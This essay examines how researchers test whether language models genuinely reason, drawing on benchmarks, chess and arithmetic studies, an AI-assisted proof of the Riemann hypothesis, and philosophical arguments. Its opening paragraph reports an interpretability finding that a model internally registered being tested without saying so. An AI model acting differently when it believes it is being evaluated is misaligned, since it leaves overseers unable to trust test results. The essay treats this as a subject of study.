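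Newer tools tend to show what a model represents but not its full computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an internal signal in words and another to reconstruct the signal from the description. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

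The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented as an early result in *Circuits Updates*, is a more direct tool for studying reasoning. It reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers, and it finds the intermediate steps of an inference more reliably than earlier versions of the lens. In the Dallas example, such a step would be Texas. Researchers would still need to intervene, as Lindsey and colleagues did with California, to show that the model uses that step.

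Researchers also disagree about whether they need a second network to make sense of a model's neurons. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that most neurons are now understandable even in very large models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. If individual neurons are as easy to interpret as this work suggests, Nikankin's decision to study them directly looks more reasonable, though people may still have chosen the wrong rules to look for.

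In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. For questions about reasoning, the methods work best on short tasks where researchers can list the possible mechanisms in advance and intervene to tell them apart.

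## Unsolved problems and unfamiliar games

GSM1k's problems were new, but their writers knew the answers and closely imitated old problems. An unsolved problem is the strictest fresh test, because there is no known solution to leak. However, someone must be able to check a proposed solution, and a single success doesn't establish a success rate, since failed attempts at other problems may go unreported.

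### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is exactly ½. These zeros govern how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. The theorem limits the error for primes up to *x* to roughly √*x*. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is off by no more than about a million.

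Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, so a model that only answered "true" would have shown nothing. The evidence is the 17-million-line proof, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Two tools confirmed that the final theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

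*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumption. Rubinstein also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted on November 25. The proof is so far shown to be correct, but Lean can't show which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude.

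### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The main evidence on that question is Alpöge's own announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem, which concerns function fields instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. For instance, the polynomial (*x* − 3)<sup>2</sup> has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 can have at most 100 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if each zero has multiplicity 5, it can have at most 20 distinct zeros. Forcing high multiplicity therefore limits how many points there are.

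Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a toy setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. This led them to try chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate some multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, or a thousand lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and cites this suggestion as one of tens of surprising contributions.

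In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. An earlier attempt gives this some support. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to prove the hypothesis when asked, though it raised the proven share of zeros on the required line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. But the later attempt had newer results to build on. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on October 6, which is related to Stepanov's argument. To test Marcus's claim fairly, researchers would need to give the same model the same results without Alpöge's guidance.

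A person and a model therefore produced the proof together. It is still strong evidence about the model, because most of the work came after the choice of a promising direction, and Alpöge credits Claude with ideas as well as calculations.

### Recall and recombination

Claude can't have recalled a finished proof, because none existed. The closest thing was a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz says the draft takes a different approach and is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready, so it would not have supplied this proof even if it had been in Claude's training data.

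It is much less clear how far Claude recombined known methods. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it. Any major new idea is therefore most likely in the estimate, which is also the part people find hardest to read. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the theorem but leaves out an arithmetic bound that it needs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

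In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need either new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that amounts to a new kind of mathematics. Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 percent of its links joined steps in different fields. That fits Tao's second possibility. But Zador isn't a mathematician, and the map comes from an automated analysis of the names of files and results. It also counts steps that only reprove published theorems, so it can't separate new connections from old ones.

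Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. But Claude can't have searched blindly, because an argument of only 100 steps, with ten options at each step, would have 10<sup>100</sup> possible paths. Something in Claude or in Alpöge's guidance must have narrowed the search to promising paths. Whether skilled recombination counts as reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined, which is discussed later.

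The proof also gives no direct evidence about the process inside the model. A finished proof leaves out failed attempts and needn't follow the order in which anyone found the ideas. Even if many checkers accept a Lean file, it can't provide the kind of evidence researchers got by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

People may still learn how original the argument is. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement about the same zeros.

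In more ordinary research, models seem to rely heavily on old ideas. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. This is compatible with the Riemann result, because a proof has a definite standard of correctness and Alpöge had already chosen a fruitful direction. Epoch's tasks required the models to judge what was worth finding.

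### Disputes over where a discovery came from

It is harder to claim that an answer can't have been in the training data when someone has already found it, even if they haven't published it. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026).

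If the team's conversations had entered the training data, the discovery could have been recall. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team can't read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the discovery would be weaker evidence that the model can make discoveries by itself, even if it recalled nothing. Two groups can also find the same natural system independently. The enzyme system alone can't show which explanation is right, but records of the instructions given to the agents would help.

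In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said that it did not properly credit the human work it rests on. Douglas, Gross and colleagues set out the criticism in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026).

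The theorem is still new despite the missing credit, and the model can't have recalled a complete proof of it. But the omission makes the model's contribution look larger than it was. For an open problem, only the part that completes the proof is certain to be new, and that part may be short. To judge how much reasoning a model did, researchers need to know where the earlier work stopped.

### Games with unexplained rules

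ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with unexplained rules. Unlike a model told to add in base 9, the player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1 percent.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. A setup is the software that shows the model the state of play, passes its moves to the game and may keep a record of what has happened. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, which Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

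How to interpret the extra 29.7 points depends on what the adaptation does. If the standard setup drops old moves from the record and the adapted one keeps them, a model might fail under the standard setup because it has lost the evidence for a rule it had already worked out. The higher score would then be the better measure of its reasoning. But if the adapted setup specified which objects mattered or which experiments to try, some of the reasoning would be built into the setup. The same problem arose when Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 use code on scrambled alphabets.

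The standard score is safer for comparing models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so comparing that score with Astra's 100 percent on a different setup would rank the two models in the wrong order. Both standard scores also contradict the conclusion many people might have drawn in March, that language models can't work out unfamiliar rules. The scores don't show how the models improved so fast. Developers could have used the eight months they had to train models on similar games, which would make the format familiar even if each game's rules were new.

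### Chess positions that nobody plays

Researchers can vary how familiar a chess position is without changing the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker made three sets of 500 positions for *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026). The first contains positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. For the second, they played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the third, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, producing boards that would almost never arise in a real game.

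A chess engine measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. Illegal moves received the maximum penalty of 1,000. The table gives the average loss, so lower is better. Values marked ≈, ≥ or ≤ are either reported only as bounds or derived from other reported figures.

| Model | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random pieces | Illegal moves with random pieces |
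|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | ≈51 | ≈493 | ≈846 | ≥70% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 11.7 | ≈72 | 298.8 | ≤30% |

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because a player who knows the rules should be able to apply them on any board. In well-known positions, 0.2 percent of Gemini's moves and 2.2 percent of Claude's were illegal. Almost half of Claude's illegal moves across the three sets were answers in an invalid format, but the general pattern also held in a second notation.

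However, legal moves may be harder to find on the random boards because the player to move can start in check, which usually leaves few legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the sets differ in more than familiarity, and they suggest that future tests match positions by the number of legal moves. They didn't test people on the random boards.

Their main measure of generalization is a ratio,

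*R* = average loss in unfamiliar positions / average loss in familiar positions.

For GPT-5, *R* rose from about 16 with minimal reasoning to about 25 with moderate reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the relative gap and suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memorization. But the ratio rose only because the loss in familiar positions fell close to zero. The difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 to 287. A large ratio also isn't unique to models that memorize text. The specialized chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which learned without human games, had an average loss about 14 times as high in its worst set as in its best.

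The results after random moves are even harder to explain as amplified recall. Those positions were not in the database, yet reasoning cut GPT-5's loss by 85 percent, compared with 77 percent in well-known positions and 65 percent with random pieces. GPT-5 also reasoned longer on unfamiliar boards, averaging about 3,400 tokens for a well-known position and 17,000 for one with random pieces. OpenAI's o1 likewise wrote more when decoding rare ciphers.

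With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 seems to have found many acceptable moves on boards unlike any in its training data, and to have failed completely on a sizeable minority. Its loss still averaged 298.8, which Pleiss and colleagues compare to giving away a knight or bishop on every move. But the standard deviation was 428, close to 458, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1,000 with that average, so most moves must have lost either very little or nearly 1,000.

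## Whether the methods agree

Most of the studies so far tested different models on different tasks, so when two of them reach different conclusions, the method may not be the reason. A closer comparison is possible for the twelve models tested on both GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic, and for addition, which researchers have studied in ways that fit all four definitions.

### Twelve models on two tests

Both tests start from GSM8K, but GSM1k replaces the problems while GSM-Symbolic changes their names and numbers. The table gives the drop in percentage points from the original problems to the new ones, so a negative number is a gain. The last two columns come from the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, before they corrected for testing 20 models. The Phi-3 models are the 128k versions, the Mistral models are v0.1, and "it" means instruction-tuned.

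| Model | GSM1k | GSM1k, other prompt | GSM-Symbolic, 2024 | GSM-Symbolic, rerun | *p* in rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 11.6 | 20.3 | below 0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 2.3 | −0.6 | 7.1 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.4 | 1.3 | −13.6 | 7.6 | 0.026 |
| Phi-3-medium | 4.4 | −0.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 0.304 |
| Gemma-7b | 4.3 | 3.6 | 24.4 | 0.3 | 0.954 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 0.190 |
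| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.5 | −1.1 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 0.043 |
| Gemma-2b | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 0.030 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.1 | not retested | – |
| Gemma-2b-it | −0.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.380 |

The studies seem to agree about model families. Zhang and colleagues flagged Phi and Mistral models, and Gemma models less strongly, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found large drops in the same three families. The studies agree less about individual models. Gemma-7b has a clear drop on GSM1k and almost none in the rerun, while its instruction-tuned version shows roughly the reverse.

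On GSM1k, five of the eleven open models have drops of more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. In the rerun, five models have a *p*-value below 0.05, but only Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B are on both lists. Two random picks of five models out of eleven would share about 2.3 models on average (5 × 5 / 11), so the overlap is no larger than chance would produce.

Mirzadeh and colleagues named "Llama3-8B" and GPT-4o as the exceptions to the general decline they found, but for Llama this fits only the instruction-tuned version. The base version's apparent gain of 13.6 points probably comes from the copying error in their table. In the rerun, both versions lost about seven points. Only the base version's drop is statistically significant, but the two drops are so similar that this matters little. Both versions also lost points on GSM1k, so the two methods agree about Llama-3-8B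 better than they appear to in the original papers.

Across the eleven open models, the rank correlation between the drops on GSM1k and those in the rerun is 0.43. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. The correlation is −0.21 with GSM1k's other prompt, even though that prompt is the closer match because it used the same eight solved examples as GSM-Symbolic.

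Two noisy tests can't agree closely even if they measure the same thing. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where reliability is the share of the variation between models that isn't measurement error. Sampling error could account for up to two-thirds of the variation among these eleven GSM1k drops, which would leave a reliability of one-third. Even if the other test were free of error and measured exactly the same property, the expected correlation would then be only √(1/3), or about 0.58. GSM1k hardly agrees with itself, either. The correlation between its drops under the two prompts is about 0.15.

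So the overlap is compatible with any level of agreement, from none to complete. It is also weak evidence about newer models, since the eleven models come from four families and have at most 14 billion weights. GPT-4o did well on both tests, but it scored so high that neither test could have detected much of a drop.

Even Phi-2, the clearest case of agreement, may have lost points on the two tests for different reasons. Weak arithmetic seems to explain most of its drop on GSM-Symbolic. It is unlikely to explain the drop on GSM1k, where the answers are no larger than GSM8K's, so that drop may be due to exposure to GSM8K instead.

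### Addition under all four definitions

Gemma-2-9B is a convenient example because it appears in studies of all four kinds, although some used the base version and others the instruction-tuned one.

| Definition | Evidence from Gemma-2-9B | Verdict on addition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems | Nearly perfect on random sums with answers of up to four digits | Reasons | There are too many such sums to memorize |
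| Changed rules | In base 8, right on 93 percent of sums whose answer stays the same, but only 14 to 16 percent of those whose answer changes | Doesn't reason | The skill is tied to base 10 |
| Changed surface | 98.9 percent of written calculations correct on GSM8K, and 98.3 percent after names and numbers change | Reasons | Accuracy hardly depends on the story |
| Internal process | Finds the ordinary sum, then tries to correct it | Depends on the standard | It uses an intermediate result, but not the method taught for base 8 |

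The first result comes from an appendix in which Mirzadeh and colleagues asked questions of the form "What is x plus y?", with at least 1,000 cases for each answer length. The short sums prove little because fewer than 5,000 pairs of positive whole numbers add up to 99 or less, and a model could have seen them all. The longer sums are better evidence, since almost 50 million pairs have a four-digit sum.

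The changed-surface result is less direct, because the written calculations also include subtraction, multiplication and division. It is also mixed. When the problems changed, accuracy fell from 99.3 to 97.6 percent on three-digit calculations but rose from 95.9 to 99.1 percent on five-digit ones.

A different changed rule would also have given a different verdict. Gemma did well on off-by-one addition, where every sum needs the same correction.

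The four verdicts conflict, but the results behind them are compatible. A model that adds reliably in base 10 and often fails to notice when the answer needs correcting would produce every result in the table. The fresh-problem and changed-surface tests agree partly because both use only base 10. They would also agree about a model that had learned only base-10 addition, by whatever method. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern of results in 2023.

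### A memorizing model and a check of its mechanism

Researchers had to infer what Gemma and Phi-2 had learned. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead trained a model without the information it needed to learn the intended method, then tested whether an internal check would detect this.

The task was to turn a request in English into a database query. For instance, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" asks for the column *website* in the table *backup*. The request uses synonyms for the real names, so the reliable way to find them is to read the schema, a short description of the table. Habibi and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one with schemas and one without, and tested both on new requests.

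| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The copy that had never seen a schema still got about 94 percent of the names right. It had presumably memorized which names usually go with which English words. Unlike memorizing whole queries, this works on new requests as long as they use familiar pairs.

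The internal check used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A model passed on a pair if it met three conditions:

- Changing the word shifted the model's preference between two possible answers by more than 0.4 logits.
- Copying in one layer's signal at that word from the original run restored at least 90 percent of the shift.
- The layer that most often worked for other pairs also worked for this one.

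The copy trained with schemas passed on 76 pairs, while the memorizing copy still passed on 59. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, and it stayed between 10 and 20 points when Habibi and colleagues varied the thresholds.

Habibi and colleagues assumed that a model can solve the task reliably only by consulting the schema. That is reasonable for database queries, and they limit their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended method. They also assumed that a model using this method would react strongly to one word, that a single layer could restore this reaction, and that it would usually be the same layer. A model that read the schema correctly but spread the work over several layers could fail the check.

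The 59 passes are a bigger problem, because the copy that produced them had never been taught to use a schema. The schema-trained copy passed only 1.3 times as often, so a pass on a given pair is weak evidence of the intended method. The second condition may be too easy to meet. The two prompts differ in a single word, so restoring the signal at that word in a very early layer is almost the same as putting the word back. The three earliest layers accounted for 89 percent of the schema-trained copy's passes. The 40 pairs that swapped synonyms produced 13 of its 17 extra passes, and the two copies passed almost equally often on the 60 pairs that swapped unrelated words.

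Accuracy also separated the two copies better than Habibi and colleagues suggest. They compare the 17-point gap in passes with a gap of about 5 points in correct names, but the gap in fully correct queries was 22 points. Adding the schema to the test separated the copies even more, with scores of 94.0 and 10.4 percent, though partly because one copy had never seen a prompt in that format. The study is good evidence that a model can score well while using the wrong method, but weaker evidence that an internal check is the best way to detect this.

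### What each test leaves unchanged

Many of the conflicting verdicts make sense once one looks at what each test keeps the same.

GSM1k uses new problems that match GSM8k's in difficulty and style, so it can show that a model is contaminated by test data but can still solve problems it hasn't seen. Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, but it still nearly matched the GSM1k score of Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

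A model can also pass robustness tests, and so appear to have a general skill, when inspecting its internals would show that it handles many special cases separately. These tests change names, numbers or stories but not the rules of the task, so a large enough set of heuristics can cover every case those rules allow. Llama3-8B's arithmetic seems to work this way. The memorizing database model is a simpler example, because the new requests reused the old pairs of words and names.

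Conversely, a model can do the right computation internally and still give a wrong answer. Du and colleagues trained small models on addition problems, some of which had wrong answers. The models often computed the true sum before a memorized answer replaced it. Output tests also require the model to present its answer in a particular way. Llama-3-8B often left the answer blank when the prompt's examples were reworded, though an internal test might have shown that its arithmetic was intact.

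*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applied two complementary methods to the same 250 GSM8K problems, using three models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The first method cut off the chain of thought. When it was cut before the first step, the largest model still answered roughly a fifth of the English problems correctly on the first try. The second method tracked how highly each layer ranked the correct answer, and the ranking followed a similar course in all 11 languages tested. But a recalled answer would also appear before any written steps, so an early correct answer doesn't show that the model calculated it.

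The researchers therefore changed one number in each problem that a model had solved without written steps in at least one of ten attempts. In English, the models still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 27 to 32 percent of the problems. These figures overstate recall, because about a tenth of the edits left the answer unchanged and a model can hit the old number by accident in ten attempts. When the researchers reworded the problems instead, the models solved 70 to 86 percent of them. The models seem to have calculated most of these answers and recalled some. The researchers needed the edited problems to show this, and they needed to read the layers to show how the answer developed inside the model.

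### Convergent validity

Psychologists have long measured traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They expect different measures of the same trait to correlate with each other (convergent validity) and to correlate less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). Bean and colleagues apply both ideas to benchmarks of abstract abilities such as reasoning.

Ranking the eleven open models by accuracy on the new problems, instead of by their drops, gives a correlation of 0.97 between GSM1k and the rerun of GSM-Symbolic. The two tests agree almost perfectly about which models solve more problems, but perhaps not at all about which ones lose points when the problems change. This agreement on accuracy is not enough, because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things, so a test of general knowledge might also produce a high correlation.

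The usual statistical models from psychology explain test scores by a few underlying abilities. Applied to language models, they often find an "ability" that is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this effect in a large collection of public benchmark results. In Kearns's alternative model, size influences ability, and ability influences the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than the psychological model and predicted scores on other benchmarks more accurately than a method based only on how performance grows with scale.

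*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Benchmarks of different capabilities often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks of the same capability did. In some cases, benchmarks with the same scoring format or task structure agreed more than benchmarks of the same concept. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore largely reflect general capability or familiarity with the format.

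A low correlation is also hard to interpret. Desai and colleagues point out that two reasoning benchmarks can disagree because one is invalid or because they measure different but legitimate kinds of reasoning. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found pairs of benchmarks that supposedly tested the same skill but ranked some models in the opposite order.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models that had done well on reasoning benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages. The paper mostly attributes this discrepancy to the benchmarks. It rejects the alternative, that its own tasks measure something else, by arguing that much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction based on meaning. That is an argument about how to define reasoning, and the low scores don't support it over the alternative.

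One way to choose is to state in advance how reasoning should relate to other abilities, as *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends. For example, a theory might predict that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with social intelligence. If a model then had an excellent reasoning score and a very poor working memory, that would be a reason to doubt the benchmark or the theory. But such theories come from research on people, and abilities may be related differently in language models.

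### What a decisive comparison needs

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits with each of several methods and comparing the correlations among all the measurements. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a framework of this kind for language models. Existing benchmarks don't fit this design well, because nobody varied their concepts and methods systematically.

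For reasoning, the traits could be addition, logical deduction and letter analogies, and the methods could be the four kinds of test. If the methods measure the skill itself, a model that does badly on base-9 addition should also do badly on other tests of addition. If it instead does badly on every task with a changed rule and well on everything else, the changed-rule tests probably measure how well it follows unusual instructions.

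The models should have known training data. Researchers could train pairs of models that are identical except that only one saw the test problems. They should also train some models to recall answers, some to use a narrow rule and some to follow a general method, as Habibi and colleagues did on a small scale. Any test that can't tell these models apart shouldn't be trusted on models whose methods are unknown.

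All four tests should use the same problems. Each problem would be paired with a fresh problem of equal difficulty, a version with a changed rule, and several versions with new names and numbers. The problems would have to be short enough for researchers to trace the model's computation. Researchers could make the internal evidence comparable with the other results by using it to predict, before seeing the answers, which versions each model will get wrong.

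Shared items would also allow a comparison within each test. Desai and colleagues use a simple model of test answers that is common in psychology. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, so that

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>).

To test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing, researchers hide a fifth of the answers and predict them twice, once assuming a single ability for both benchmarks and once assuming a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict the hidden answers better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. The same method could show, for example, whether one ability is enough to explain results on both fresh problems and problems with changed rules.

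Finally, the comparison needs error bars small enough to separate the models. In the GSM-Symbolic rerun, Llama-3-8B's drop had a standard error of about 3.4 points, judging by its *p*-value. Generating more versions of the same 100 problems would hardly reduce that error, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,200 original problems. Researchers would also need about 40 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.43 between two tests, and more if many came from the same families.

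## Whether "genuine reasoning" names one property

The tests gave conflicting verdicts on Gemma-2-9B's addition, although one description of the model fitted all the results. The verdicts conflicted partly because the phrase "genuine reasoning" covers three questions: where an answer came from, how far the success extends to new cases, and what process produced the answer. Any one of these can vary while the other two stay the same.

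If one pupil learns column addition from a teacher and another invents it, they follow the same steps and can solve the same sums, so only the origin differs. If two programs look up sums in tables that their programmers copied from a calculator, they have the same kind of origin and process. But if one table stops at 9 + 9 and the other at 99 + 99, one program covers 100 sums and the other 10,000. Two pupils might also learn different methods at school. To work out 36 + 59, one adds the columns and carries, while the other adds 60 and takes away 1. Both methods work for any two whole numbers, so only the process differs.

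Researchers often measure one of these properties and draw a conclusion about another. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured reach by changing the names and numbers in school math problems, but concluded that the models lacked a particular process, logical reasoning.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side always responds sensibly. The list is finite because English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

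The machine would pass any test based only on what it says, including one on base-9 addition. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and many people agree that it doesn't think. If they are right, thinking can't consist of any pattern of correct answers.

Block accepts that Martians with mental processes very different from ours could be intelligent. He rules out only processes like the machine's, and gives two different reasons. The first is about origin, and he illustrates it by comparing the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The second must be about process, because he allows that the list could in principle come into existence without programmers and still denies that the machine is intelligent. He says the machine's processing lacks "richness", but admits that he can't say much about what richness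 is.

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. By his own rough estimate, it would need 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That is a good answer about definitions, but a machine that is only logically possible is a poor model of real systems. The Qwen2.5-7B model that learned to solve most eight-person Knights and Knaves puzzles has about 7 billion weights. There are roughly 10<sup>24</sup> such puzzles, or more than 100 trillion for each weight, so the model can't have stored all the answers. If a real system can solve a wide range of problems, that is strong evidence against pure lookup, even though the range of problems it solves is distinct from the process it uses to solve them.

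### Reasoning as search

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from near-verbatim memorization and from what they call comprehension, which uses learned associations that still hold when the text is reworded. One of their examples of comprehension is a multiple-choice question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. A model can answer it just by associating "people" with "populated areas".

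Reasoning, on their account, is a search through intermediate states:

*s*<sub>1</sub> = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), *s*<sub>2</sub> = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>), …, *s*<sub>k</sub> = *f*<sub>k</sub>(*s*<sub>k−1</sub>).

Here *x* is the problem and each *f* is a step. The search ends at the first state that meets a stopping condition. The choice of the next step and the number of steps, *k*, depend on what the search has found so far.

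Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others shows why *k* has to vary. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6 after three divisions. For 55 and 34, it takes eight divisions to reach the answer, 1, so a solver that always stopped after three would get it wrong.

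Nwadike and colleagues say explicitly that reasoning can be internal under this definition, noting that Stephen Hawking could still reason after he lost the ability to speak. They doubt that language models can do much reasoning internally, because a model chooses each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Writing out steps gets around this limit, because each new token brings another pass through the layers.

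The limit applies only to searches of unlimited length. In principle, a model with dozens of layers could complete a short search in some of them and carry the answer unchanged through the rest. People can't search indefinitely in their heads either. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), also describes an experimental model that repeats an internal computation before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after few repetitions but "glow sticks" after more. The model doesn't fully meet the definition, because researchers can set the number of repetitions, but it did take extra steps without writing them out.

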